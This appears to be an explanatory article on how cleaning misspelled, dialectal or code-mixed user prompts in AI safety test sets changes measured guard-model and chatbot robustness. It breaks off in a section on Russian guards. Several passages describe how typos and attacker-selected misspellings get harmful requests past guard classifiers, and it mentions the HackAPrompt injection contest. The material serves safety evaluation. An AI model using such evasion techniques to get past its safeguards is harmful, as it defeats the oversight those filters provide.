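# Cleaning Real-User Prompts in Safety Test Sets and What It Does to Measured Robustness

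## Safety test sets, guard models and the kinds of noise in real prompts

A safety test set is a fixed collection of harmful prompts, often with harmless ones as controls, that developers use to score how safely a chatbot or its filters behave. Some of these prompts come from real users, who misspell, abbreviate, write Hindi in Latin letters and switch languages mid-sentence. Test set makers often normalize such prompts before using them, which means fixing the spelling, converting the script, or turning dialect and slang into standard prose. The text as the user typed it is the raw prompt, and the normalized version is the cleaned prompt. Because a system has to handle raw prompts once it is in use, a good score on cleaned ones may not reflect how safely it behaves in use.

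How much cleaning changes depends on what there was to clean. Below is one harmless question in six forms.

| Form | Raw prompt | What cleaning does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard English | Why does my rice keep sticking to the pot? | Nothing |
| With typos | Why does my rcie keep stickign to the pot? | Restores the standard sentence exactly |
| Romanized Hindi | mera chawal bartan mein kyun chipak jata hai | Converts the letters to Devanagari, the usual script of Hindi, or translates everything into English |
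| Code-mixed Hindi and English | mera rice pot mein kyun stick ho jata hai | Replaces the words of one language, once someone has decided which |
| Dialect (African American English) | Why my rice be sticking to the pot? | Rewrites the grammar |
| Casual text | rice keeps sticking to the pot lol why | Adds a capital and a question mark, reorders the words, drops "lol" |

The typos are easy to fix because there is one right answer and a spelling checker can find it. The romanized question can be cleaned by converting its script, which keeps every word, or by translating it, which replaces them all. Editing the dialect question can change its meaning without the editor noticing. In African American English, "be sticking" describes a habit, so an editor who "corrects" the sentence to "Why is my rice sticking to the pot?" turns a question about a recurring problem into one about a single occasion.

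### The kinds of noise

Noise here means any departure of a prompt from standard edited writing, deliberate or not, and the word implies no judgment of the writer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), for which native speakers of five languages rewrote simple questions the way users might type them, uses the term more narrowly. It counts only typos, stray spaces and scanning errors as noise, and classifies romanization, register and dialect separately.

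Three pairs of terms are easy to confuse. A typo such as "rcie" is accidental, while a respelling such as "sooorry" is deliberate and expresses feeling. A Turkish speaker who types "s" for "ş" on an English keyboard falls somewhere between, because they know the right letter but have no key for it. Code-mixing means using words from two or more languages in one message, while script-mixing means using letters from two or more writing systems. The code-mixed rice question uses only Latin letters, so it mixes no scripts. It would mix both if the writer had put the Hindi words in Devanagari and left "rice" in Latin letters. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, while register is the style a writer picks for the occasion. The same person can write a formal letter or a text to a friend, and can use dialect or not in either.

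Estimates of how many real prompts are noisy depend heavily on what the researchers counted as noise. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, had GPT-4 label 500 inputs from a collection of real chatbot conversations and found noise in more than 40%. That figure includes messages with unrelated content, although it is cited as the share with typos and bad grammar. At the low end, *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, found spelling errors in 9% of free-form queries.

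In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), real users wrote in spoken and formal style about equally often, while language models simulating users almost always wrote formally. People also write less carefully when they know they are talking to a machine. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar than messages to a chatbot, with no significant difference in how much information they contained.

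### What a guard model does, and how to score it

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the chat model, that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides the work into prompt moderation, where the guard judges the user's request by itself, and response moderation, where it judges the chat model's reply in light of the request. A system can run the first check before the chat model answers and the second afterwards. *FreoStream* (2026) compares guards in both positions with guards that check the reply piece by piece while the chat model is still writing it.

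A guard model can work better when it reads both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example of a reply about "how to use food flavorings", which looks innocent until the prompt shows that the phrase stood for chemical reagents. Noise in the prompt most affects guards that check it before the chat model answers. A guard that also reads the reply has cleaner text to check, because the chat model usually answers in standard prose even when the question is badly typed.

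A guard may have to inspect every message, so there is pressure to keep it small and fast. *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, with 8 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), among the widely used open guards. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a guard with 395 million parameters, and *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that is 23 to 90 times smaller than competing guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a fortyfold cut in computation for Anthropic's guard system, partly from linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that work from a model's internal activations rather than from the text.

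An evaluator scores a guard by running a test set through it and comparing the guard's labels with the correct ones. Evaluations often reuse the same test sets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores its guard on seven English sets of prompts, including ToxicChat, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and largely follows the selection used to evaluate an earlier guard, WildGuard. One test-set maker's editing decision can therefore affect many published scores.

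Three rates matter for reading such scores.

- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful prompts that the guard labels safe. If a set has 200 harmful prompts and the guard passes 14 of them, the miss rate is 7%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless prompts that the guard labels unsafe. If the guard flags 6 of 300 harmless prompts, the rate is 2%.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of harmful prompts to which the chat model gives an unsafe reply, as a judge (often another language model) labels it. If 10 of 200 harmful prompts draw an unsafe reply, the rate is 5%.

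A guard that labels everything unsafe never misses a harmful prompt, so the miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, especially when prompts are noisy. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested guards on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless controls. One family of guards caught nearly every misspelled harmful prompt but also flagged misspelled harmless ones, so its low miss rate was not evidence of robustness.

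Attack success depends on the chat model as well as the guard. Suppose the guard above sits in front of a chat model. The guard lets through 14 of the 200 harmful prompts, and the chat model refuses 9 of those, leaving 5 unsafe replies. The miss rate is then 7% and the attack success rate 2.5%. The gap can be much larger. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guard that had blocked all 100 harmful requests blocked none of them when the text arrived inside an image. Attack success barely rose with one chat model behind the guard, because that model refused most of the requests unaided. It rose by 45 points with another model, which refused only 14 of 100 unaided. Bassani and Sanchez use "attack success rate" for a guard's miss rate under attack, so it helps to check whether a figure counts failures of the guard alone or of the guard and chat model together.

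### Why spelling matters to a model

Chat models and guard models generally process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary that holds common words whole and rarer words in pieces. Each token has a number that maps to a vector (a list of numbers), and the model computes with the vectors. Altıntaş and colleagues explain that one tokenizer may hold "dogs" as a single token while another builds it from "dog" and "s". The vocabulary is chosen largely by frequency, so a tokenizer built from web pages where "teh" is common may well have a token for it, while one built from edited text probably won't.

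A typo changes how the tokenizer splits a word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is one token. With a stray letter added, "youneg" becomes two tokens, "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to youth. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that at the same rate of corruption, changing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words did. But for the same amount of token disturbance, losing a content word shifted a model's representation of the sentence more than misspelling one.

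In some harmful prompts, a single noun reveals the harm. If that noun is misspelled, the tokenizer may split it into two or three fragments. A small classifier that saw only the whole noun in training has learned to associate harm with a vector that is no longer in the input, and the rest of the sentence may look like any other request for instructions. A larger chat model also receives fragments, but it can often recognize the intended word.

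In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three chat models questions one character at a time and found that the models' internal states came to encode the original words. When the researchers removed those rebuilt words from the early layers, accuracy fell sharply, so the models were relying on them. The 7- and 9-billion-parameter models lost between 2 and 9 points of accuracy on character-by-character input, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost 31 to 36.

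Those three models come from different families, so size is only one possible explanation. Tsuji and colleagues compared models within one family, Gemma 2, on questions that each model could answer when the text was clean. After a typo in one important word, the smallest version (2 billion parameters) still got 86% right and the largest (27 billion) got 95%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found smaller losses in larger Gemma models, across several languages.

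Some evidence suggests that model size has only a limited effect on robustness to altered text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. On average, the models lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on altered text, and the choice of tokenizer mattered more. Typos and similar errors, which the study classes as noise, were an exception to this pattern. This suggests that a bigger model copes better with typos, but not necessarily with romanization or missing accents. Small models can also make good use of context. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) tested whether BERT, an older and much smaller model, could choose between words with the same letters in a different order, such as "form" and "from". BERT chose correctly about 97% of the time using only the surrounding sentence, but that sentence was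 clean.

### The gap between guard and chat model

Typos create a safety risk when the guard model fails to recognize a harmful request that the chat model still understands. The request then passes the filter, and the only remaining defenses are the chat model's training to refuse and any check on the reply. If neither model can understand the request, the worst result is a muddled reply.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) shows that typos can make malicious prompts harder to detect from a model's activations even when the model still understands the request. Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the capital of "Crance", replied that the user probably meant France and answered Paris. Across three chat models, a judge found that the model had understood the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of pairs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a linear probe on Llama's activations caught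 85.4% of malicious prompts with typos, compared with 97.4% of clean ones.

The probe's loss came from reading only the last token of the message, which was close to the typos. A typo strongly affects the activations near it, but the effect is mostly gone some ten tokens later. A more powerful classifier reading the same position lost just as much, so the probe's small size was not the cause. Classifiers that pooled the whole message lost at most half a point on the same typos. A guard can therefore fall behind its chat model because it is small or because it reads the wrong part of the message. A guard as large as the chat model can also fall behind if it was trained on too little unusual text, which is how Bassani and Sanchez explain the failure of guards on enciphered prompts.

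Typos can also change whether the chat model itself refuses. Among 294 pairs of malicious prompts, David and colleagues found 27 in which the typos changed the decision, 15 towards complying and 12 towards refusing.

If a system is scored on cleaned prompts but receives raw ones in use, its score may be wrong. Inflation measures the direction and size of this error. It is the miss rate on raw prompts minus the miss rate on their cleaned versions, so it is positive when cleaning makes the system look better, as one might expect. It is negative for a guard that treats odd spelling as suspicious, because that guard misses fewer harmful prompts when they are raw. Cleaning can also remove information. When Zhang and Yu rewrote terse messages to a chatbot into the style people use with human agents, a classifier of user intent (not of harm) became slightly less accurate.

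### Ordinary noise and noise chosen to get past a filter

Most people who misspell a prompt are in a hurry or unsure of the spelling. A few do it to get past a filter, and the text alone may not show the reason. David and colleagues note that the everyday typing errors they tested would also work as an attack that requires no resources. People also respell words on purpose without bad intent, as in "sooorry".

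What separates the two cases statistically is selection. An ordinary user's typos fall where they fall, and the user sends one version. Someone testing a filter can send several and keep whichever gets through. Suppose that each of five misspellings of a prompt has a 20% chance of passing the guard, independently of the others. One misspelling picked at random passes 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. (Misspellings of the same prompt are not really independent, so the true difference will usually be smaller.)

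Bassani and Sanchez report results both for random typos and for the most effective typo an attacker could pick for each prompt. The attacker's typos gave worse results for 13 of their 15 models. Even their random typos are harsher than what a typical user produces, because they put one in every keyword of the prompt. Tsuji and colleagues also targeted the words that mattered most to the answer, whereas Tao and colleagues corrupted characters anywhere in the text. All three studies concern misspelling, but their results describe different things. A guard's miss rate on raw prompts from ordinary users estimates how often it will fail with such users, but sets no upper limit on what a person who keeps trying can get through.

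## How test sets come to be clean, and the reasons for cleaning them

Many safety test sets never contained a raw prompt. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) lists HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests as "manually crafted" in its survey of earlier test sets. Both are among the seven sets on which Qwen3Guard's developers scored their guard. Researchers wrote those prompts, so there is no user's version to compare them with and no way to measure inflation. Other test sets start from real users' messages, which lose their noise in stages.

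### Two sources of real prompts

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected *WildChat*, a log of about a million conversations, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. They joined separate turns into conversations, removed personal details such as names and phone numbers, and replaced IP addresses with codes. These steps don't correct spelling or select by language, and only 53% of the turns are in English. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.5% of the users' turns, so the log contains many prompts that a safety test set could use.

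Users pasted some of the prompts in the log instead of typing them. Many of the attempts to get around the models' refusals are exact copies of prompts that circulate online. One of them appears 3,903 times, from only 211 users. A pasted prompt has its original author's spelling, so it isn't evidence of how the person who pasted it writes.

The HackAPrompt datasets come from a competition, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), in which contestants tried to make a model print a set phrase against its instructions. More than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts, most of them written by hand. One dataset holds 560,161 prompts that people tried out in a practice interface, of which 7.7% worked. The other holds 41,596 that contestants formally submitted, of which 83.2% worked. The success rates differ largely because contestants could test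 prompts before choosing which to submit. A collection of only successful attacks would omit all the failures in the practice set.

WildChat is a better source than the contest prompts for studying ordinary noise. A contestant's odd spelling may be a tactic, and contestants, unlike ordinary users, had a reason to trim their text because the scoring rule penalized long prompts.

### Filters, duplicates and rewriting

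Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, built a safety test set of about 43,000 prompts from seven sources, including WildChat. They removed prompts that were "empty, non-English, extremely short, or excessively long", reasoning that malformed or badly sized inputs would make generating or scoring replies unreliable. That is sensible for their purpose of comparing the safety of models' visible reasoning with that of their final answers, but the language rule alone excludes nearly half of WildChat's turns.

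A language filter can also remove messages that are partly English. A program has to identify the language of each message, which is harder when the message is short or mixes languages. For example, it could label "mera rice pot mein kyun stick ho jata hai" as either English or Hindi. The length rule most affects people who type a few keywords instead of a sentence. In *WaLLM*, the study of a WhatsApp chatbot, keyword lists made up 11% of the queries that users typed themselves.

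Some researchers also filter by label. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies how ordinary conversations go wrong and is not a safety test set, but it shows how much data a few reasonable rules can remove. It started with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, 46% of the total, and excluded conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The unclassifiable group consisted mainly of "inputs too ambiguous to categorize". Badly typed messages are probably more common in that group than in the rest of the log, so a test set maker who applied the same rule would remove some of them without checking spelling.

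The next step is deduplication. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates so that repeated prompts and lightly edited attack templates would not dominate the results. WildChat, for example, contains 3,903 copies of one prompt. Repetition is common in other live data too. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from a website where users judge chatbots against each other. About a quarter of each day's prompts were similar to one from an earlier day.

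Li and colleagues compared prompts by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A deduplication program will often treat a long prompt and a copy with one typo as the same item and keep only one, because the two share almost all their words. The question "Why does my rice keep sticking to the pot?" has nine different words. A copy with one typo shares eight of them, and the two versions together contain ten, so the similarity is 0.8. In a prompt of 50 different words, one typo leaves 49 shared out of 51, or 0.96. Running deduplication after making paired prompts can therefore delete half of each pair.

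Rewriting also makes test sets cleaner. The WhatsApp chatbot in *WaLLM* showed users a list of questions that others had asked. Before adding a question, a language model checked that it was in English and made sense alone, then made small edits such as "correcting errors, adding emojis". A test set built from that list would have tidy prompts with emojis that the writers never typed. Xie and colleagues describe the safety test set HEx-PHI as drawn from existing datasets and then "extended and revised by LLMs and human experts". Normalization can also replace one variety of a language with another, as when a maker converts prompts in Arabic dialect to standard Arabic.

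(The word "normalization" in a dataset's documentation does not always refer to the text. Li and colleagues use "field normalization" for giving the columns of their seven sources the same names.)

Some prompts have been through a language model before any researcher sees them. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, point out that certain dictation tools use a language model to clean up a spoken request before sending it. They simulated this on arithmetic, coding and multiple-choice questions with five chat models. Relative to the original written questions, lightly tightening the wording lowered accuracy by 7 to 8%. Compressing the request lowered it by 24%, or by 15% when they counted only the items whose meaning a judge considered unchanged. Simulated keyboard errors lowered it by only 3% on average. The study measured accuracy, not safety, but it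 is a reason to be careful about having a language model tidy a test set, because the tidying can do more damage than the typos did.

### SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench is a safety test set that excludes noise by design and then adds it back separately. It has 440 harmful requests, ten for each of 44 categories. Nine researchers assembled them from 3,656 prompts in ten earlier test sets, editing where necessary and writing new ones where there were too few. Only 26 of the 440 match an earlier prompt exactly.

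Under the guidelines, these collectors had to imitate what people would actually write, but also make every prompt "Grammarly correct, and phrased in instruction-style", meaning as a command. These requirements conflict, and Xie and colleagues explain the second as a way to hold style fixed so that they could vary it independently. They then produced 20 variations of every request, 8,800 prompts in all. Six variations change the writing style, five add a persuasion technique, four use encodings or ciphers, and five translate the request into another language. GPT-4 wrote the style and persuasion variations, and Google Translate produced the translations.

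The table gives results for the variations closest to ordinary noise and for the one that turns commands into questions. Compliance is the share of requests the chat model fulfilled, which is the attack success rate defined earlier. The other columns give the change in percentage points.

| Chat model | Compliance on base prompts | Misspellings | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
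| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +12 | +14 | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 | +3 | +6 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +8 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +1 | +9 | +10 | −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +12 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −2 | −4 | −1 | −8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +2 | −11 | 0 | −13 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +1 | 0 | +12 | −11 |

Averaged over the eight models, misspellings raised compliance by 3.4 points, slang by 1.3 and dialects by 5, but the effects differed by model. Misspellings raised Gemma's compliance from 18% to 30%, while slang and dialect each lowered it to 14%. For GPT-4o, misspellings raised compliance slightly, and slang and dialect raised it much more. A test-set maker therefore can't correct a score for noise by subtracting a fixed amount.

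Many of the changes are also too small to distinguish from chance. With 440 prompts and a compliance rate near 30%, two runs can randomly differ by about 6 percentage points, and only Llama 3 8B and Gemma clearly changed by more than that with misspellings. The true margin is probably narrower, because this estimate treats the runs as unrelated samples when they share the same underlying requests.

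The last column suggests that standardizing prompts doesn't always make a model look safer. Six of the eight models complied less often when the request was a question, and for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat the drop was 8 to 13 points. The guideline about commands made these three models look less safe, because a user who asks a question would have met more refusals than the base prompts suggest.

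A fall in compliance can also mean that the model did not understand the prompt. The clearest case is translation into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi. GPT-3.5, Gemma and the two Llama models complied 20 to 60 points more often than in English, while Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat complied 20 to 58 points less often. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to those three models' poor command of the languages. They scored nonsensical replies as refusals. The translations were also made from grammatical English sentences, so they leave out Tamil typed in Latin letters or mixed with English.

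The variations are simulated noise. The "slang" is what GPT-4 produces when asked for slang, and a paraphrase can change the request as well as its style. Human annotators and the automated judge both compared each reply with the base prompt, not the version the model received. This keeps the standard constant across variations, but a model that fully answered a paraphrase could be scored as refusing if the paraphrase had changed the request.

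All of this dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. The 2026 experiment by David and colleagues on typos in malicious prompts is consistent with the mixed results for misspellings. Typos changed 9% of decisions, but in both directions, so compliance rose by only about 1 percentage point. Some decisions change even when the prompt stays the same. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean question twice, 7.5% of the outcomes flipped, even with random sampling turned off.

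### The case for cleaning

The best argument for cleaning is the one behind SORRY-Bench. Suppose a guard misses more harmful prompts among those with typos than among the rest of a log. Spelling may be the cause, but people who misspell may also ask about different things or write shorter messages. Separating these explanations requires two versions of the same request, so someone has to rewrite the original. This is a strong reason to make cleaned prompts, but not to discard the raw ones, since the comparison needs both.

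Cleaning also helps annotators agree. Of the information-seeking questions in *WaLLM*, 11% were ambiguous because of missing context or spelling errors. If two annotators interpret a garbled prompt differently, they may label it differently, and the guard's score then partly measures their disagreement. Xie and colleagues' annotators each needed about two hours to judge replies to the base prompts and about five hours for as many replies to the varied prompts, which included the translations and ciphers.

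Annotators and the model under test don't need to see the same text, though. In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues showed annotators the base request while the models answered the varied one. On a shared sample of 100 replies, the annotators' agreement averaged 90.5% on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. A test maker working with real prompts can do something similar by showing annotators a plain paraphrase beside the raw text and sending the model only the raw text. The method is riskier with real prompts because the paraphrase is a guess about what the user meant. In SORRY-Bench the clean request came first, so its meaning was known.

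Comparing results across languages requires new text. If a maker collects harmful prompts separately in English and Hindi, the two sets will differ in topic and severity, and either could explain a difference in miss rates. Translating one set of requests removes most of that problem, but it doesn't show how the guard handles Hindi as people type it. A maker who wants to compare languages and also test everyday Hindi needs both a translated set and a collected one.

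Another argument for cleaning is that a test set should cover many kinds of harm, but this doesn't require changing how real users' prompts are worded. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user turns in WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. A random sample of 440 flagged turns would therefore contain about 390 sexual ones and leave about 50 for fraud, weapons, self-harm and everything else. A maker who wants ten prompts in each of 44 categories will have to select heavily and probably write some from scratch. Selecting prompts doesn't change their wording, and the new ones don't have to be grammatical.

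Privacy usually calls for small edits. Zhao and colleagues used automated tools and their own rules to find names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages, and the rest of the message could stay as it was. The stronger privacy argument for rewriting more is that spelling itself can identify someone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might link one user's conversations through the coded IP addresses and browser information, and a rare misspelling that recurs across messages might link them too. That could justify rewriting long or sensitive conversations in full, but it is a weak reason to rewrite a test set of single short requests from different people.

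Prompts that nobody can read have no clear label, so the maker of a test set can drop them, but it is hard to decide what counts as unreadable. About 22% of the typed queries in *WaLLM* needed additional context, such as "can you give me a range", which looks defective on its own. In 63% of these cases, the previous question and answer supplied that context. The maker can include that exchange in the test item and leave the user's words unchanged. It also helps to record how many prompts were dropped and why, because a rule that removes more noisy prompts than clean ones changes the score in much the same way as correcting the spelling.

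### How common noise is

Cleaning real prompts would hardly matter if nearly all of them were well written. Published estimates of how much text is poorly written range from under a tenth to almost all of it, mostly because researchers count different things in different kinds of text.

In *WaLLM*, 9% of typed queries contain spelling errors, but eight of the 96 adult English speakers in the group sent 83% of those queries, so the figure mostly reflects how eight people type. *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about one prompt in eight contains a typo, but its 61,000 prompts come from Python programs on GitHub. Developers wrote these prompts into their software and could revise them at leisure, so they are poor evidence of what users type into a chat window.

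*PromptSet* shows how unreliable spelling checkers can be. The checker flagged about 28,000 errors, which filtering cut to 16,989. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 33 to 40% were real errors. The same problem may affect *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), in which people and AI agents talked in group chats and the people made about twice as many spelling errors as the agents. One model's error rate was close to the human rate. Either the model misspelled words, perhaps to pass as human, or the checker flagged words that were spelled correctly.

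Whether errors are counted per word or per message makes an even larger difference. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), citing a 2014 study by Lyddy and colleagues, reports that about a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling. If those departures fell independently, about 94% of ten-word messages would contain at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Under the same assumption, errors in 9% of ten-word queries would mean errors in only about 1% of words. The per-word rates therefore differ by a factor of about 25, although "a quarter" and "9%" look fairly close. Part of the gap comes from deliberate spellings, which count as departures in a text message but might not count as errors in a query.

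A higher figure also circulates, that over 40% of user inputs contain typos, dropped punctuation or odd capitals, but no measurement supporting it has turned up. The nearest match is the count by Wang and colleagues, which was not limited to errors of this kind. The claim may come from that count, repeated without its broader definition. Without a better source, the 40% figure is not usable as an estimate of how common typos are.

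Anyone who counts noise in their own log has to define noise first. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* uses four types of typo: a wrong key, an extra key, a missed key and two letters in the wrong order. Under that definition, "rice keeps sticking to the pot lol why" is a clean prompt, but it is noisy if the definition also includes missing capitals, missing punctuation or slang.

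## Whether to correct spelling: what typos do to guard models

Correcting typos may change how a guard model classifies a prompt, even though it usually leaves the request unchanged and so looks like the safest kind of cleaning. The model may miss a harmful prompt because it is misspelled, or flag a harmless one for the same reason. A test set that contains only harmful prompts can reveal the misses but can't show whether the model wrongly flags harmless prompts.

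### Fifteen guards with and without typos

Bassani and Sanchez took the 100 harmful prompts of SimpleSafetyTests and added 100 harmless ones as controls. A program then put one typo into every keyword of each prompt. Each of four runs used a single kind of typo (a dropped letter, an added letter, a replaced letter or two neighboring letters swapped), and a fifth run mixed them. The added and replacement letters came from nearby keys on a US keyboard, so the typos look like real typing mistakes.

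The 15 models include guards from Meta (Llama Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Google (ShieldGemma), the academic guard MD-Judge, and a general chat model, Mistral 7B, which the researchers prompted in two ways to act as a guard. The table shows nine of the 15. The "worst typo" column counts a harmful prompt as missed if the guard failed to flag it in any of the five runs.

| Guard | Misses, clean | Misses, mixed typos | Misses, worst typo | False alarms, clean | False alarms, mixed typos |
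| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 8% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 23% | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 28% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 25% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 40% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
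| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 12% |

Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice because it accounted for 56% of guard downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025. Its miss rate rose from 1% to 8% with mixed typos and to 20% with the worst typo for each prompt. With only 100 prompts, a measured 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Most other guards did worse. Averaged over the 11 models outside the Granite family, the miss rate was 9% on clean prompts, 23% with mixed typos and 42% with the worst typo. Correcting the mixed typos in a test set would therefore more than halve the average miss rate without any change to the guards.

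Extra letters did the least damage. They raised the average miss rate of those 11 models to 15%, while dropped, replaced and swapped letters raised it to between 23% and 26%. One likely reason is that an extra letter leaves all the original letters in order.

The failures also cluster on certain prompts. The five runs got 11%, 6%, 13%, 9% and 8% of the harmful prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B. If the failures had been independent, about 39% of the prompts would have got through in at least one version, but only 20% did. An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore learn more from misspelling five prompts once each than from misspelling one prompt five ways.

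### Why the test needs misspelled harmless prompts

Typos made Granite Guardian 3 2B flag many more harmless prompts. It flagged 3% of them when they were clean, 50% when they had mixed typos, and 62% when every typo was a wrong letter. It missed one clean harmful prompt and no misspelled ones, so it would look immune to typos if only misses were counted.

A guard that treated every misspelling as a sign of harm would have the same miss rate, and only testing on misspelled harmless prompts can show the difference.

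Counting both the harmful and the harmless prompts reverses the ranking. With mixed typos, Granite Guardian 3 2B labeled 150 of the 200 prompts correctly and Llama Guard 3 8B labeled 192. On clean prompts, they labeled 196 and 199 correctly. Correcting the spelling would therefore make the two guards look nearly equal, even though Granite Guardian blocks half the harmless questions when their keywords are mistyped. Inflation would not reveal this problem because it compares only misses, and it would be −1 percentage point for Granite Guardian.

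Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the Granite models learned to flag text that departs from well-formed English, regardless of its meaning. Another of their tests supports this. When they disguised the keywords of harmless prompts with look-alike characters, each of the four Granite models flagged more than 90% of the prompts.

Training is a plausible cause, because a guard can learn that odd writing means harm if nearly all the oddly written examples in its training data are harmful. Developers reported training on attack examples only for the Granite models and MD-Judge. But MD-Judge flagged no misspelled harmless prompts and missed a quarter of the misspelled harmful ones, so training on attacks doesn't always teach a guard to treat odd writing as harmful. A guard can also catch misspelled harmful prompts without frequent false alarms. The 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.1 missed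 only 1% of harmful prompts with mixed typos and flagged 10% of the harmless ones, a fifth of its predecessor's rate.

The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. The typos are harsher than ordinary ones, but the harmful prompts are very explicit, and Bassani and Sanchez expect guards to do worse on subtler ones. They tested only English prompts, mostly on models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and left out commercial moderation services. Their list of models also predates Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

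### Noisy Polish

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, built a Polish test set of 900 texts, 700 harmful and 200 safe, and made a noisy copy of it. Each noisy text has 1 to 20 changes, such as missing accents, keyboard slips, scanning errors and dropped or swapped letters. Most of the texts are answers from chat models, which rarely contain typos. The results therefore measure how guards handle noisy Polish in general more than how they handle users' prompts.

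The scores are macro F1, the average of the guard's F1 scores for "safe" and "unsafe". The F1 score for "unsafe" combines the share of unsafe texts that the guard labels unsafe with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct, and the score for "safe" is calculated the same way. A perfect guard scores 1, and a guard that labels everything unsafe scores 0.44 on this set.

| Model | Clean | Noisy |
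| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, further trained on all the Polish data | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| HerBERT, trained on the hand-labeled Polish data only | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| HerBERT, trained on all the Polish data | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted without examples | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted without examples | 0.69 | 0.70 |

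A buyer who relied on clean-text scores would choose the wrong guard model. The further-trained Llama Guard has the highest clean score in the study, about 0.01 above HerBERT (a small Polish relative of BERT) trained only on hand-labeled data, but it scores about 0.10 below that HerBERT model on noisy text.

Adding about 140,000 machine-translated examples to HerBERT's training data slightly improved its clean score but worsened its noisy one. This may be because machine translations contain few typos. A developer who chose training data by the clean score would have kept the translations and got a guard that handles noise less well.

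GPT-4.1's macro F1 fell far more than HerBERT's, so a large general model isn't necessarily the more robust choice. Macro F1 combines both kinds of error, so these scores don't show whether the noise made GPT-4.1 miss more harmful texts or flag more safe ones.

### Newer guards on altered Russian

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) gives both error rates and includes newer guards. It describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English, and compares it with 14 others on clean and altered Russian requests. Eight kinds of alteration turn 345 clean harmful requests into about 2,750 altered ones. Two of the eight insert or replace symbols within the text, which is fairly close to typing errors. The results cover more than typos, because the other six change the capitalization (in three ways), convert the text to Latin letters, simulate typing with the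 wrong keyboard layout, or rewrite the request informally.

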